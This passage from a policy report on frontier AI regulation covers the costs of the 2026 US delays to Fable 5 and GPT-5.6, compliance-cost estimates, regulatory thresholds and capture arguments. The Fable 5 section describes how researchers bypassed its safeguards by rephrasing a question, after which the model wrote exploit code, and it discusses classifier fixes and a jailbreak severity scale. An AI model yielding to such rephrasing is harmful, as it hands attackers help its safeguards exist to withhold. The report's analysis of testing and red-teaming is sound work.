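A developer can follow every rule and still not know what a court will decide after an accident. Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty with a safe harbor, which is legal protection for companies that meet set conditions. Ball suggests it as a reward for certification. Connecticut's pilot offers weaker protection, because the certificate only helps a company's case. The Great American AI Act would protect auditors from lawsuits, except over willful misconduct.

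If the law protected both the developer and the auditor, an injured person might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues call this a "liability gap". Because fear of lawsuits could deter good auditors, they support limited protection, but only for auditors who follow established best practices.

Strong protection would also give a developer less reason to fix dangers the auditor missed. It would undermine part of Ball's own argument about insurance, too. A company that can't be sued needs less liability insurance, so insurers would have less power to make it improve its safety.

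### Tests that count abroad

A developer that sells worldwide would like one test to satisfy every government. Microsoft and Google have asked for some form of recognition across borders. Ball thinks foreign governments would accept a private auditor more readily than an American agency whose policies change with each president. Brundage and colleagues want audits that several countries consider legitimate, partly so that no single government can capture the system.

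Governments may disagree about what a shared test should measure. An American auditor might focus on hacking and biological weapons, while a European regulator might also want to test for risks to fundamental rights. The shared test could cover the dangers that both care about, and each government could add its own tests for the other risks. This would spare the developer some, but not all, of the repeated testing.

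Recognition also requires trust between governments. A country that accepts a foreign test risks a mistake by a tester it doesn't control, and it may suspect the tester of favoring companies from the tester's own country. The action against Anthropic probably made that trust harder to build. Nolan reports that politicians across Europe took it as a warning against relying on American technology, and governments that agree are unlikely to want to rely on American tests.

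## What a delayed release costs

Clear rules would help developers plan for a delay, but the delay would still cost money. In June 2026 the US government held up two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after OpenAI first offered it to a few approved customers. Neither company has said how much money it lost, but enough is known about both cases to estimate the kinds of costs a delay imposes and their rough size.

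### Fable 5: withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only a small number of trusted organizations got Mythos 5, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to media reports cited by Fortune (2026), they only had to rephrase a question. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched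 both models off for everyone.

Much of the disruption came from the use of export controls, which restrict who may use a product, when any user could exploit the weakness in the safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept serving its American customers, but an American criminal could also have kept using the Amazon technique.

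Anthropic then tested how much the technique would help an attacker. It found that several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. If this is right, the bypass offered attackers almost no extra help, and the order kept almost nothing from them that they couldn't get elsewhere.

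Anthropic had a stake in the result, however, and the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Officials could reasonably have worried that the technique would also work on more dangerous requests. Anthropic says it exposed none of the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart.

The two sides also disagree about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said on 13 June that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the flaw and that the issue was "easily resolved", according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. If Sacks is right, Anthropic could have avoided some of the delay by fixing the flaw sooner. Anthropic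 says it moved quickly even though the behavior was a borderline case.

The fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment makes the order harder to justify, because the old safeguards were supposedly so weak that Fable 5 was too dangerous for foreigners to use.

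The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to catch many requests that were probably harmless, leaving a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and has Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answer instead. Anthropic promises to reduce these false positives but doesn't say how common they are. The false positives continued after the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day.

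### GPT-5.6: two weeks with approved customers

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while officials built a system for testing new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios describes this as the first time the US government has asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate; no particular flaw prompted the request.

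On 26 June OpenAI gave roughly 20 partners access to the model. It shared the names of proposed customers with the government, which responded with feedback. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. The government then cleared the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

Altman described the process in a television interview that day (CNBC, 2026). When officials testing the model reported a problem, OpenAI would either fix it or argue that the behavior was desirable. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" as a result and called the government's technical ability impressive.

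Altman's statement that OpenAI made many changes during its talks with the U.S. government is evidence that the delay improved safety somewhat. OpenAI had already spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks against its own safeguards, and government testers still found things it agreed to fix. But Smillie (2026) points out in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that Altman did not say what the changes were. They might have closed a serious hole in the safeguards or only adjusted the wording of some refusals. Altman also had a good reason to be polite, since the same officials would review OpenAI's next model.

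OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, has safeguards against hacking that block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI admits that these safeguards can also interfere with harmless use, though users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It doesn't say how much of the increase in blocking came from the government's review and how much it had already planned.

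OpenAI cooperated with the restricted launch but objected to it. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. This is consistent with Altman's praise, since a company can find the tests useful and still object to officials choosing its customers during testing. Altman told CNBC that government testing was good as long as the process was understandable, fair and quick.

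The process was probably not fair. Forkast reports that the government allowed the broad release of GPT-5.6 even though AISI's findings suggested that its jailbreaks might be more severe than Fable 5's. If so, the government was stricter with the less serious problem. A developer that loses sales because of uneven treatment has a better complaint than one that loses them under a rule applied equally to everyone.

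### What Anthropic's accounts show

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that the government might take action similar to the suspension again and that this could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story. The story gives no figure for sales lost to the suspension. The prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but these relate to events in February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

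The suspension covered the last 18 days of the second quarter. Before the suspension, Anthropic had reportedly projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for that quarter, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports actual revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million. The suspension may still have cost Anthropic money, because the quarter might have been even better without it.

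A rough calculation shows why the loss would be hard to see. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day that quarter, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and customers could still use older Claude models. If the suspension cut revenue by 10% while it lasted, Anthropic lost about $230 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. Anthropic beat its projection by much more than that.

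Growth slowed in the third quarter, from about 144% to 47%. The lost days can't explain this, because Fable 5 returned on the first day of that quarter. Some customers might have left during the suspension and stayed away, but Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) blames other factors, including unpopular Opus models, concerns about how Fable retains data and an impressive rival from OpenAI. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan.

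FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI companies, estimated the cost by updating its predictions after the order:

| Forecast | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of a stock market listing by 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Low-end estimate of market value 90 days after listing | $750 billion | $627 billion |

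The central revenue forecast didn't change, partly because the order didn't restrict the models behind Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing programming product. The order mainly made bad outcomes more likely. After the government lifted the controls, the low-end valuation recovered to about $720 billion, and Anthropic went public in November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

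These are one forecaster's judgments rather than measurements, but they make sense. Eighteen days without one product does little harm to a company growing this fast. Investors have more reason to worry that the government could impose another delay, perhaps a longer one.

### How long a model stays ahead

The cost of a delay could be small compared with a company's revenue but large compared with what one model earns. In his June essay for Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues that developers recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay therefore shortens the time a developer has to recover that cost.

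Ball doesn't put numbers on this, but the loss is simple to calculate. If a model would stay ahead for *T* days after its planned release, and the government delays only that model by *d* days, it loses *d*/*T* of its time ahead and, with steady daily revenue, the same share of that period's revenue. For example, if *T* is 120 days, GPT-5.6's 13-day delay takes away 13/120, or about 11%, of each.

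The result depends on *T*, which nobody outside the companies knows well:

| Days ahead of rivals | Lost to a 13-day delay | Lost to an 18-day suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 22% | 30% |
| 90 | 14% | 20% |
| 120 | 11% | 15% |
| 180 | 7% | 10% |

By September, Anthropic was publishing test results for Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model it had released in June. Therefore, 90 days may be more realistic than 180.

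Revenue is unlikely to be steady, and the cost of a delay depends on how it changes over time. A delay postpones the launch but not the day a rival overtakes the model, so the developer loses the last days of the sales period rather than the first. If sales grow steadily from zero as customers adopt the model, those last days bring in the most revenue, and a 13-day delay costs 1 − (107/120)², or about 20% of the total. If sales start high and fall steadily to zero, it costs only (13/120)², or about 1%.

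These figures also leave out revenue from the developer's older model, which many customers will keep paying for while they wait. FutureSearch reports that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens (the small chunks of text a model produces) for the new models and $25 for Opus. A customer who went back to Opus and used it just as heavily would still have paid Anthropic half as much. If everyone did this, an 18-day suspension in a 120-day period would cost 7.5% of the revenue instead of 15%.

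OpenAI may have lost even less from its existing customers. It priced Sol at $30 per million output tokens and Terra, a cheaper GPT-5.6 model, at $15. OpenAI says Terra costs half as much as GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 cost the same as Sol. Customers who kept using GPT-5.5 for the extra two weeks therefore paid the same price per token as they would have for Sol, and twice what they would have paid for Terra. OpenAI's losses would have come mostly from new customers and from work that only Sol could do.

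If the government delays every developer equally, rivals catch up later too, so each developer still gets its full time in the lead. At an interest rate of 10% a year, receiving the same revenue 13 days late costs about 0.4% of it. The developer also has to pay for any computers that sit idle. But an American rule can't delay every competitor, and Altman told CNBC that Chinese open-source models were "getting very good". Any customers who switch to those models during the delay may not come back.

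The two delays in 2026 partly canceled out. From 26 to 30 June, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could sell its best model to the general public. Fable 5 was then on sale for eight days before GPT-5.6, so OpenAI was behind Anthropic for eight days rather than 13. Anthropic's delay didn't help OpenAI against its other rivals. Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week of OpenAI's launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

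Ball's argument is sound, and a delay of two or three weeks could plausibly cost a developer a tenth of what it expected to earn from a model, which is serious but not crippling. His more alarming prediction was that officials would keep refusing broad releases until they had a safety standard. The data centers now under construction would then have too few customers, because serving 100 approved companies would not justify spending $100 billion on a data center. But officials cleared both models within a few weeks without publishing a standard. Ball may still be right about what longer restrictions would do.

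### Defenders, users and lessons from real use

A delay harms users as well as the developer. The order against Anthropic covered Mythos 5, the version meant for security teams, and they lost access for two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access for more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Bove. Foreign partners had to wait longer, and on 9 July Quartz still described Mythos 5 as restricted to a narrow set of American organizations.

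Attackers may have lost much less in those two weeks. If Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, criminals could have used it instead. In its system card, OpenAI makes a related argument for releasing GPT-5.6 widely. In OpenAI's tests, the model was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gives defenders a chance to repair their systems. OpenAI warns that this chance may shrink as models get better at attacking.

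A limited release can also help defenders if they get access first. Anthropic itself gave Mythos to selected organizations before it released Fable. A bank that gets a model two weeks before criminals do can spend those weeks fixing its software. The effect on security therefore depends on who gets early access. A release to 20 partners will leave out nearly every hospital and small software company, although they also have software to fix.

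The approved partners also got a head start over their competitors. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics worry a system with no published criteria or right of appeal lets the government discriminate between companies. The critics are mainly worried about developers, but the same problem affects customers. A software company that could use Sol on 26 June had 13 days to build products with it while its rivals waited. Ball worries more broadly that the companies on such lists will tend to be those that already have economic and political power.

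Ordinary users mostly lost convenience. Theo Browne, who runs a chatbot platform and had tried GPT-5.6 early, wrote that losing access had quickly started to drive him "insane", according to Axios. Most people had never used the model and could keep using GPT-5.5 while they waited two weeks for the improvement.

Delay also affects how developers learn to improve safeguards. Ball argues that nobody can work out good safeguards by thinking alone, and that Anthropic needed large-scale use of Fable 5 to make its strict filters less annoying without making them less safe. OpenAI partly agrees, since it said its preview was meant to test whether legitimate users could still do normal work. But testing with 20 organizations chosen for their trustworthiness can't show how a filter will treat a student who writes clumsy questions about computer viruses.

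This argument is stronger for false positives than for missed attacks. Annoyed customers complain about false positives, so a developer can learn about them from real use with little harm. But a successful attacker has no reason to report anything, so the developer may learn of a missed attack only after the damage is done. A short preview followed by a broad release seems a reasonable compromise, provided the preview stays short.

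There is little sign that either delay slowed research. OpenAI could keep using GPT-5.6 internally while it waited. The order against Anthropic was more intrusive because, as Bove notes, it would also have applied to the company's foreign employees. Some work may have slowed if researchers couldn't use the company's best model for 18 days, but Anthropic hasn't reported any slowdown.

### Would planned testing have been faster?

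Developers may spend part of a delay fixing a fault and part of it waiting for officials to start work, agree or reply. Earlier testing could shorten the waiting, which benefits nobody, while keeping the repairs that make the model safer.

This would probably have worked for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been discussing the release with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models on 12 June, according to Axios. If CAISI had run its full evaluation in the two weeks after that, the model might have been ready for public release on or soon after 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI was also planning two more weeks of attacks by human testers before a general launch. Altman had told staff in a memo that he hoped for a broad release a "couple of weeks later", which is what happened. Part of the 13 days may therefore have been time OpenAI would have spent testing anyway.

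The process was also new, and officials had not yet finished the framework required by the June executive order. Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. If several agencies must approve a model and none is clearly in charge, a developer may have to answer the same questions several times. Altman expected the next review to be "much smoother".

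Fable 5 raises a different problem because the bypass came to light after the release. Anthropic had worked with the US government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and further tests might still have missed the phrasing that Amazon's researchers found. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. If so, officials need a way to decide which jailbreaks justify taking a model off the market. Otherwise, they could end up withdrawing models every few weeks.

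Anthropic has proposed such a scale and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. The government could then have given Anthropic a few days to fix the filter while Fable 5 stayed on sale.

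The companies designing this scale would also have to follow it, so they might be tempted to set the threshold for intervention too high. Government testers should be able to score a jailbreak themselves instead of relying on the developer. But even an imperfect scale would have given both sides a more specific question to argue about in June than whether the model was a threat to national security.

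Planning can't help much if the government has too few testers, and even a team with enough time to test every model can build up a backlog. Suppose one team needs 13 days per model and five developers each submit a model every three months. That makes 20 models and 260 days of work a year. If the models arrive at random times, some will arrive while the team is busy, and the average model will wait about 16 days before its test begins. If each developer instead submits a model every two months, the team has 390 days of work a year, and the backlog grows for as long as developers keep up that pace.

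Real submissions may be even more bunched, because developers like to respond to one another's launches with their own. A second team would help a lot. Exempting small updates to models that officials have already tested would also help a lot, although officials would then have to decide which updates are small.

### Late releases in the European Union

Europeans have often waited longer than Americans for new AI products, and opponents of AI regulation frequently cite this as evidence against it. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but didn't bring it to the EU until July. Apple brought Apple Intelligence to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones the following spring. Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, long after its American launch.

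Regulation explains much of this, but it was mostly privacy and competition law rather than regulation of frontier models. Ireland's data protection regulator asked Google for more information about Bard's effects on privacy and raised concerns about Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large technology platforms. All these products arrived before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Companies may have been cautious because they knew the Act was coming, but it didn't yet require them to test anything.

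Britain kept nearly the same data protection law after leaving the EU, yet it got Bard at the same time as the United States, so the text of the law can't fully explain the delay in the EU. How regulators enforce the law, the size of the fines a company might face, and languages probably matter too. Companies also choose where to launch first, and a company that dislikes a law has an incentive to blame it for a delay it would have wanted anyway.

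The AI Act could still cause delays, because a developer has to finish its documentation and risk assessments and might launch elsewhere in the meantime. But no European official has to approve the model, so there is no queue like the one that could form in Washington. To measure the Act's effect, researchers could compare the gap between American and European launch dates before and after August 2025, with Britain as a control. They would have to exclude Fable 5, which Europeans lost access to for 18 days in June 2026 because of an American order.

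## Compliance costs, smaller firms and regulatory capture

Even a rule that never delays a release costs money to follow. Much of that cost is the same for every firm, so it takes up a larger share of a start-up's budget than of a large developer's. Some critics conclude that regulation will leave fewer firms able to compete, and some suspect that the largest developers ask for regulation for that reason.

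### What developers have to pay for

Much of the cost is staff time. Someone has to read the law, work out what it requires, write the safety framework and prepare a report on each new model. Under the Illinois law, developers have 72 hours to report certain safety incidents, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A developer therefore needs somebody on call at weekends, whatever its size.

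Tests and audits add outside fees and take up staff time. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, an Illinois auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, which staff have to collect. Testers also need computing power to run the model, and the developer may have to supply it. METR accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for its investigation at OpenAI.

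Understanding the law and writing the first framework costs a small firm about as much as a large one. Reports and tests recur with each new model, so a developer that releases ten models a year pays more than one that releases a single model. Audit costs are partly fixed, because a large company has more systems to examine, but even a tiny one needs an auditor who understands frontier models.

### Where the €400,000 and 17% figures come from

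Opponents of the EU's AI Act often cite two figures for compliance costs that come from research on products far smaller than a frontier model. The figures are up to €400,000 for one AI system, or up to 17% of development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) repeats both and applies the first to "AI systems and models".

In late 2020, the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, carried out a study for the European Commission on the cost of complying with AI rules. Their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* estimates the yearly cost of meeting five requirements for a hypothetical average AI system worth €170,000. The requirements cover training data, record-keeping, information provision, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Existing employees' time costs €10,977,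 and outside services and extra staff bring the total to €29,277, or 17.22% of the system's value. Many companies already do some of this work, and after allowing for that, the study puts the extra cost at 11%.

The €400,000 figure comes from a different part of the study, about quality management systems, which are a company's procedures for checking its own products. A health software specialist at Philips described a firm with 100 employees and no such system that wanted to sell one medical device. Setting up the system and getting the device assessed would cost between €193,000 and €330,050, and maintaining the system would cost another €71,400 a year, so the first-year total could reach €401,450. A second product would use the same system and add only €13,000 to €37,500 for its own documents and review, so €400,000 is not the cost per product.

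Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (2021), a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, brought these figures to a wide audience. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the study's researchers objected, pointing out that the main requirements covered only high-risk systems, which they took to be about 10% of the total, and that the 17% figure applied only to companies that did none of the required work already. Mueller expected costs of €10.9 billion a year by 2025. The study's estimate for that year was about €1.5 billion, including outside assessments, when it counted only high-risk systems and allowed for work that companies already did.

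CEPS's objection to the €400,000 figure was less convincing. Its own study gives that total, though CEPS complained that Mueller had probably just added two of its figures together. A better objection is that Mueller applied the figure to the wrong size of firm. According to Tech Monitor, he used it for a small business with up to 50 employees, but the study's highest estimate for a firm of 50 is €319,000.

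The Commission told Tech Monitor that companies had to make their systems accurate and robust anyway if they wanted to sell them. Mueller replied that if this was true, it undermined the need for the law. The Commission answered that fundamental rights and safety could not depend on companies' good will. Both have a point. If good companies already do this work, requiring it adds little to their costs but also does little to improve their products. Most of the benefit comes from companies that would otherwise have done less.

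Other estimates of compliance costs vary widely. The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* puts the initial cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per application, with similar recurring costs. Checking compliance would add up to €7,500. The Commission's scrutiny board gave that assessment a negative opinion. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE estimates initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company of about 50 people, and up to €150,000 a year after that, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*.

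All of these estimates concern high-risk products, such as AI in medical devices or machinery, so a frontier developer would have costs of this kind only if it sold such a product itself. The estimates don't cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which the Council of the EU and the European Parliament later added to the Commission's proposal.

The figures are more relevant to start-ups that build such products, and they suggest a real problem. The CEPS study assumes that half of most set-up costs, and all yearly costs, are the same for firms of any size. By the study's formula, a firm with 100 employees would pay €2,600 to €4,000 per employee in the first year, while a firm with ten would pay €17,700 to €25,200 per employee. The study warns that the initial expense could keep small firms out of the market, and some interviewees said they might avoid regulated products altogether.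 Workshop participants suggested letting small firms share a quality system, or subsidizing their tests as Singapore does.

### Estimates for frontier models

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is more useful here because it covers general-purpose models. It estimates the cost of complying with a demanding European Parliament draft that would have required internal tests, independent evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system.

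The analysis estimates that the developer of a model trained with 10^24 operations invests about €61 million and spends about €0.8 million on compliance, or 1.34% of the total. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the investment is about €2 billion and the compliance cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07%. Compliance is cheap for everyone in this range, but its share of the budget is about 19 times as large for the smaller developer because compliance costs grow much more slowly than investment.

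The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and some of its assumptions make compliance look cheaper than it may be. It assumes every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. If a smaller developer spent €10 million on staff, compliance would take about 2.7% of its budget instead of 1.34%. The analysis also assumes a team of five could do the extra internal testing of the largest model in a little over five months, or about 4,300 hours of work. In 2025, OpenAI described more than 5,000 hours of testing for its biological safeguards alone. But even if the real cost were ten times the estimate, it would still be under 1% of what the developer of the largest model invests.

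The estimate also predates the final Act and its code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply. The final duties differ from the Parliament's draft, so the figures are only a rough guide to what developers pay now.

Official estimates for the American state laws are little help in working out what developers will pay to comply. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. It gives no figure for developers, because the committee was examining the effect on the state budget. The version of the bill the committee examined would also have required annual audits from 2030. The final law left out that requirement, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

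In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, the American Enterprise Institute asked several language models to read the state's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours compliance would take. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. If an hour of staff time costs $200, that is $214,000 to $562,000. The higher figure is about 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million.

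It is hard to know how far to trust language models' estimates of compliance costs. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* used three models to estimate how many hours complying with a proposed federal reporting rule would take in the first year. Officials had estimated 333 hours, while ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. AEI concludes that officials systematically underestimate costs, but the models' estimates differed by a factor of four, and one was lower than the officials' figure. A survey of the hours developers spent on compliance in 2026 would be much better evidence.

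The Illinois audits could cost more than all this paperwork, but developers don't have to buy one until 2028. The requirement covers only developers with revenue above $500 million, so even a $5 million audit would cost less than 1% of revenue.

### The same cost for a large developer and a start-up

Suppose a law costs every AI developer $1 million a year, which is roughly in line with The Future Society's estimates. A developer that spends $1 billion a year would use 0.1% of its budget on compliance. A start-up that spends $5 million would use 20%, enough to pay four engineers $250,000 each. This cost could easily put the start-up out of business.

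Lawmakers can avoid this with a threshold, below which a developer doesn't have to comply. New York uses two. Its law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves some duties for developers with revenue of at least $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The table shows the share of spending that the $1 million would take from four imaginary companies, depending on who has to pay it:

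| Company | No threshold | Computing threshold | Computing and revenue thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, spends $1 billion, revenue $2 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Start-up, spends $5 million, trains small models | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Mid-sized developer, spends $100 million, trains above 10^26 operations, revenue $50 million | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Research lab, spends $1 billion, trains above 10^26 operations, no revenue | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

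The start-up couldn't afford to train a frontier model, so the computing threshold protects it from compliance costs. Training with 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours if each chip performs a thousand trillion operations a second. At $2 an hour, the chips alone would cost about $56 million. If the start-up did raise that money, the $1 million for compliance would add less than 2%.

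Firms that only build products on other companies' models don't count as frontier developers in New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. This excludes the great majority of AI start-ups. The mid-sized developer's real share would still be a little above zero, because every frontier developer must publish a transparency report.

### What the thresholds miss

The research lab in the table spends as much as the large developer and might build an equally dangerous model, but it is exempt from the heavier duties because it has nothing to sell yet. Illinois counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a rich parent company can't avoid those duties by moving its research into a subsidiary, but this doesn't cover a lab whose money comes from independent investors.

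New York's original law would have covered the lab. It applied to companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computing overall, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But a spending test leaves out developers that find a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

A fixed computing threshold also covers more firms as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every year, the $56 million training run would cost $7 million after three years, and the threshold would cover some start-ups. The Future Society counted no models above 10^26 operations in 2023. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) reports that the largest training runs were approaching 10^27 by January 2026. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large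 developer so that it continued to cover only well-resourced companies at the frontier. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues, lists which companies to cover among the design decisions California faces in implementing the law.

Governor Newsom raised a different objection when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024. He said it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and would have applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions". A small model used to decide who gets a loan may do more harm than a large one used to write poems. This is a reason to have separate rules for risky uses, as the EU does, but not to make every start-up comply with rules about biological weapons.

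Some companies will also try to fit themselves into the exemptions. Yew and colleagues use the term "avoision" for following the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They compare it to Chrysler designing a car in 2001 to count as a light truck and so avoid stricter environmental rules. An AI company might similarly add a human reviewer who approves whatever the system suggests, or present a commercial model as scientific research. Yew and colleagues admit that there is little evidence of this under the AI Act so far. If it does happen, large companies will probably be better at it because they can afford more lawyers, and exemptions intended for small firms could help their biggest rivals.

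### Open-weight developers

A revenue threshold could exempt a small open-weight developer with a very capable model, because a developer that gives its model away may earn little from it. It would not exempt a company like Meta, which earns its money elsewhere. The EU's AI Act has partial exemptions for open-source models, and Yew and colleagues connect these to the Act's aim of supporting innovation. The exemptions don't remove the extra duties for models that pose systemic risk.

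For open-weight developers, what a rule requires matters more than the cost of complying. Writing a safety report costs about the same whether or not other people can download the model. But developers can't recall downloaded copies, so a duty to shut down every copy of a dangerous model would amount to a ban on open release. According to Steptoe, earlier California proposals required a "kill switch" for certain AI, but SB 53 does not. The 2025 version of New York's bill didn't require one either, and it didn't hold companies liable for further training of frontier models, according to National Law Review.

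These details matter to start-ups even if no rule applies to them directly. Many build their products on open-weight models because they can't afford to train their own. If a law led large companies to stop releasing such models, these start-ups would have to pay a closed developer or use a worse model, even though they had no compliance costs of their own. Microsoft's proposed exemption for open-weight models would avoid this harm.

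### Two versions of the capture argument

The argument that frontier AI regulation serves large firms usually has four steps:

1. Large developers ask for regulation.
2. The rules cost smaller rivals more in proportion to their size.
3. Some rivals therefore leave the market or never enter it.
4. The rules therefore serve the large developers rather than the public.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three, because a rule can help large firms and also protect the public, as a ban on unsafe aircraft presumably does. To show that the public loses, critics also need to show that the rule prevents little harm, or that a different rule would prevent as much harm with less damage to competition.

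David Sacks made the best-known version of the argument in October 2025, while he was President Trump's AI czar. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. On this view, large developers exaggerate the dangers to get heavy rules that their rivals can't afford to follow, and the remedy is less regulation.

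The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) warns of a slower process, in which companies take control of the officials who enforce a law. Its example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years. This is a good argument against letting a captured agency decide who may enter a market. It applies much more strongly to licensing than to a law like SB 53, because an agency that only receives safety reports can't keep a new developer out.

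Other critics also distrust the companies but want stronger rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large developers' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse".

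In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call on Congress to set up a new expert agency. They argue that the government never dealt with the power of large technology companies over cloud computing, search engines and app stores, on which AI now depends. If they are right, leaving AI unregulated wouldn't create a fair market for start-ups, since the largest companies would still control much of what start-ups need.

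Sacks's argument implies that large developers will support strict laws, preferably ones that also cover their smaller rivals, while the other critics' argument implies that the developers will resist strict laws and offer weaker ones that they helped write.

### What the companies have lobbied for

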